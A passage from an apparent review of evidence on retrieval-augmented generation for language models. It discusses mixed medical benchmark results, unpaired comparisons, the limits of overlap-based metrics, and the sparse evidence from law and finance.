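Reviews can also leave out losses found in the original studies. Amugongo and colleagues report that retrieval brought clear improvements on two of MIRAGE's five question sets and smaller ones on the rest, but GPT-4 did worse with retrieval on the other three. Some of the comparisons they describe also aren't paired. One liver disease system ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but its developers compared it with ChatGPT on GPT-3.5. Another study compared physician-written decision rules with a model that searched patient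 records, which shows that the system was useful but not what retrieval added to the model.

### Outside medicine

The pooled evidence comes from medicine, and no comparable estimate seems to exist for law, finance or engineering. Nearly all the reviews that cover a single field in any depth are also about health care.

Brown and colleagues come closest to covering the other fields. Their 128 studies include 13 from software engineering, but hardly any from finance or law. They set out partly to compare models with and without retrieval, but did not pool the results because the designs and metrics differed too much. They describe evaluation in the field as "overlap-heavy". The usual scores were exact match, which requires the same words as the gold answer, and F1, which measures how many words the two answers share. These scores suit short answers such as names and dates, but not a page of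 legal or medical advice.

At least one survey covers retrieval methods in law (cited in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, 2025). *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that earlier legal AI systems invented citations, whereas those with retrieval tend to cite real documents that are out of date or incomplete for the purpose. If so, a test that checks only whether a cited case exists would show a larger improvement than one that checks whether the case supports the answer. The paper offers no pooled figures, but the errors that Magesh and colleagues found in commercial tools fit its description.

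In finance, researchers mostly compare one retrieval system with another. Burke and Hernandez (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval*, tested ways of searching US company filings. When the system searched small passages but gave the model the larger sections around them, its answers won 65% of comparisons against answers based on ordinary passages. This result helps developers who have already chosen retrieval, but it doesn't show how much retrieval improves the model's answers compared with giving it no documents. An answer can also win a comparison without containing fewer false figures.

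The medical average may not apply to fields such as law and finance, partly because the documents retrieved may differ. Of the 157 studies in the JMIR review, 119 used public sources or a mix that included them, and only 27 used an institution's private documents. *Retrieval-augmented generation in medicine* (2026) also found that research relies mainly on public data. The medical average may therefore understate what retrieval adds when the documents are private, such as a bank's internal rules or a law firm's contracts. That reason to expect a larger gain does not hold for published statutes and case law, which models have often seen in training.
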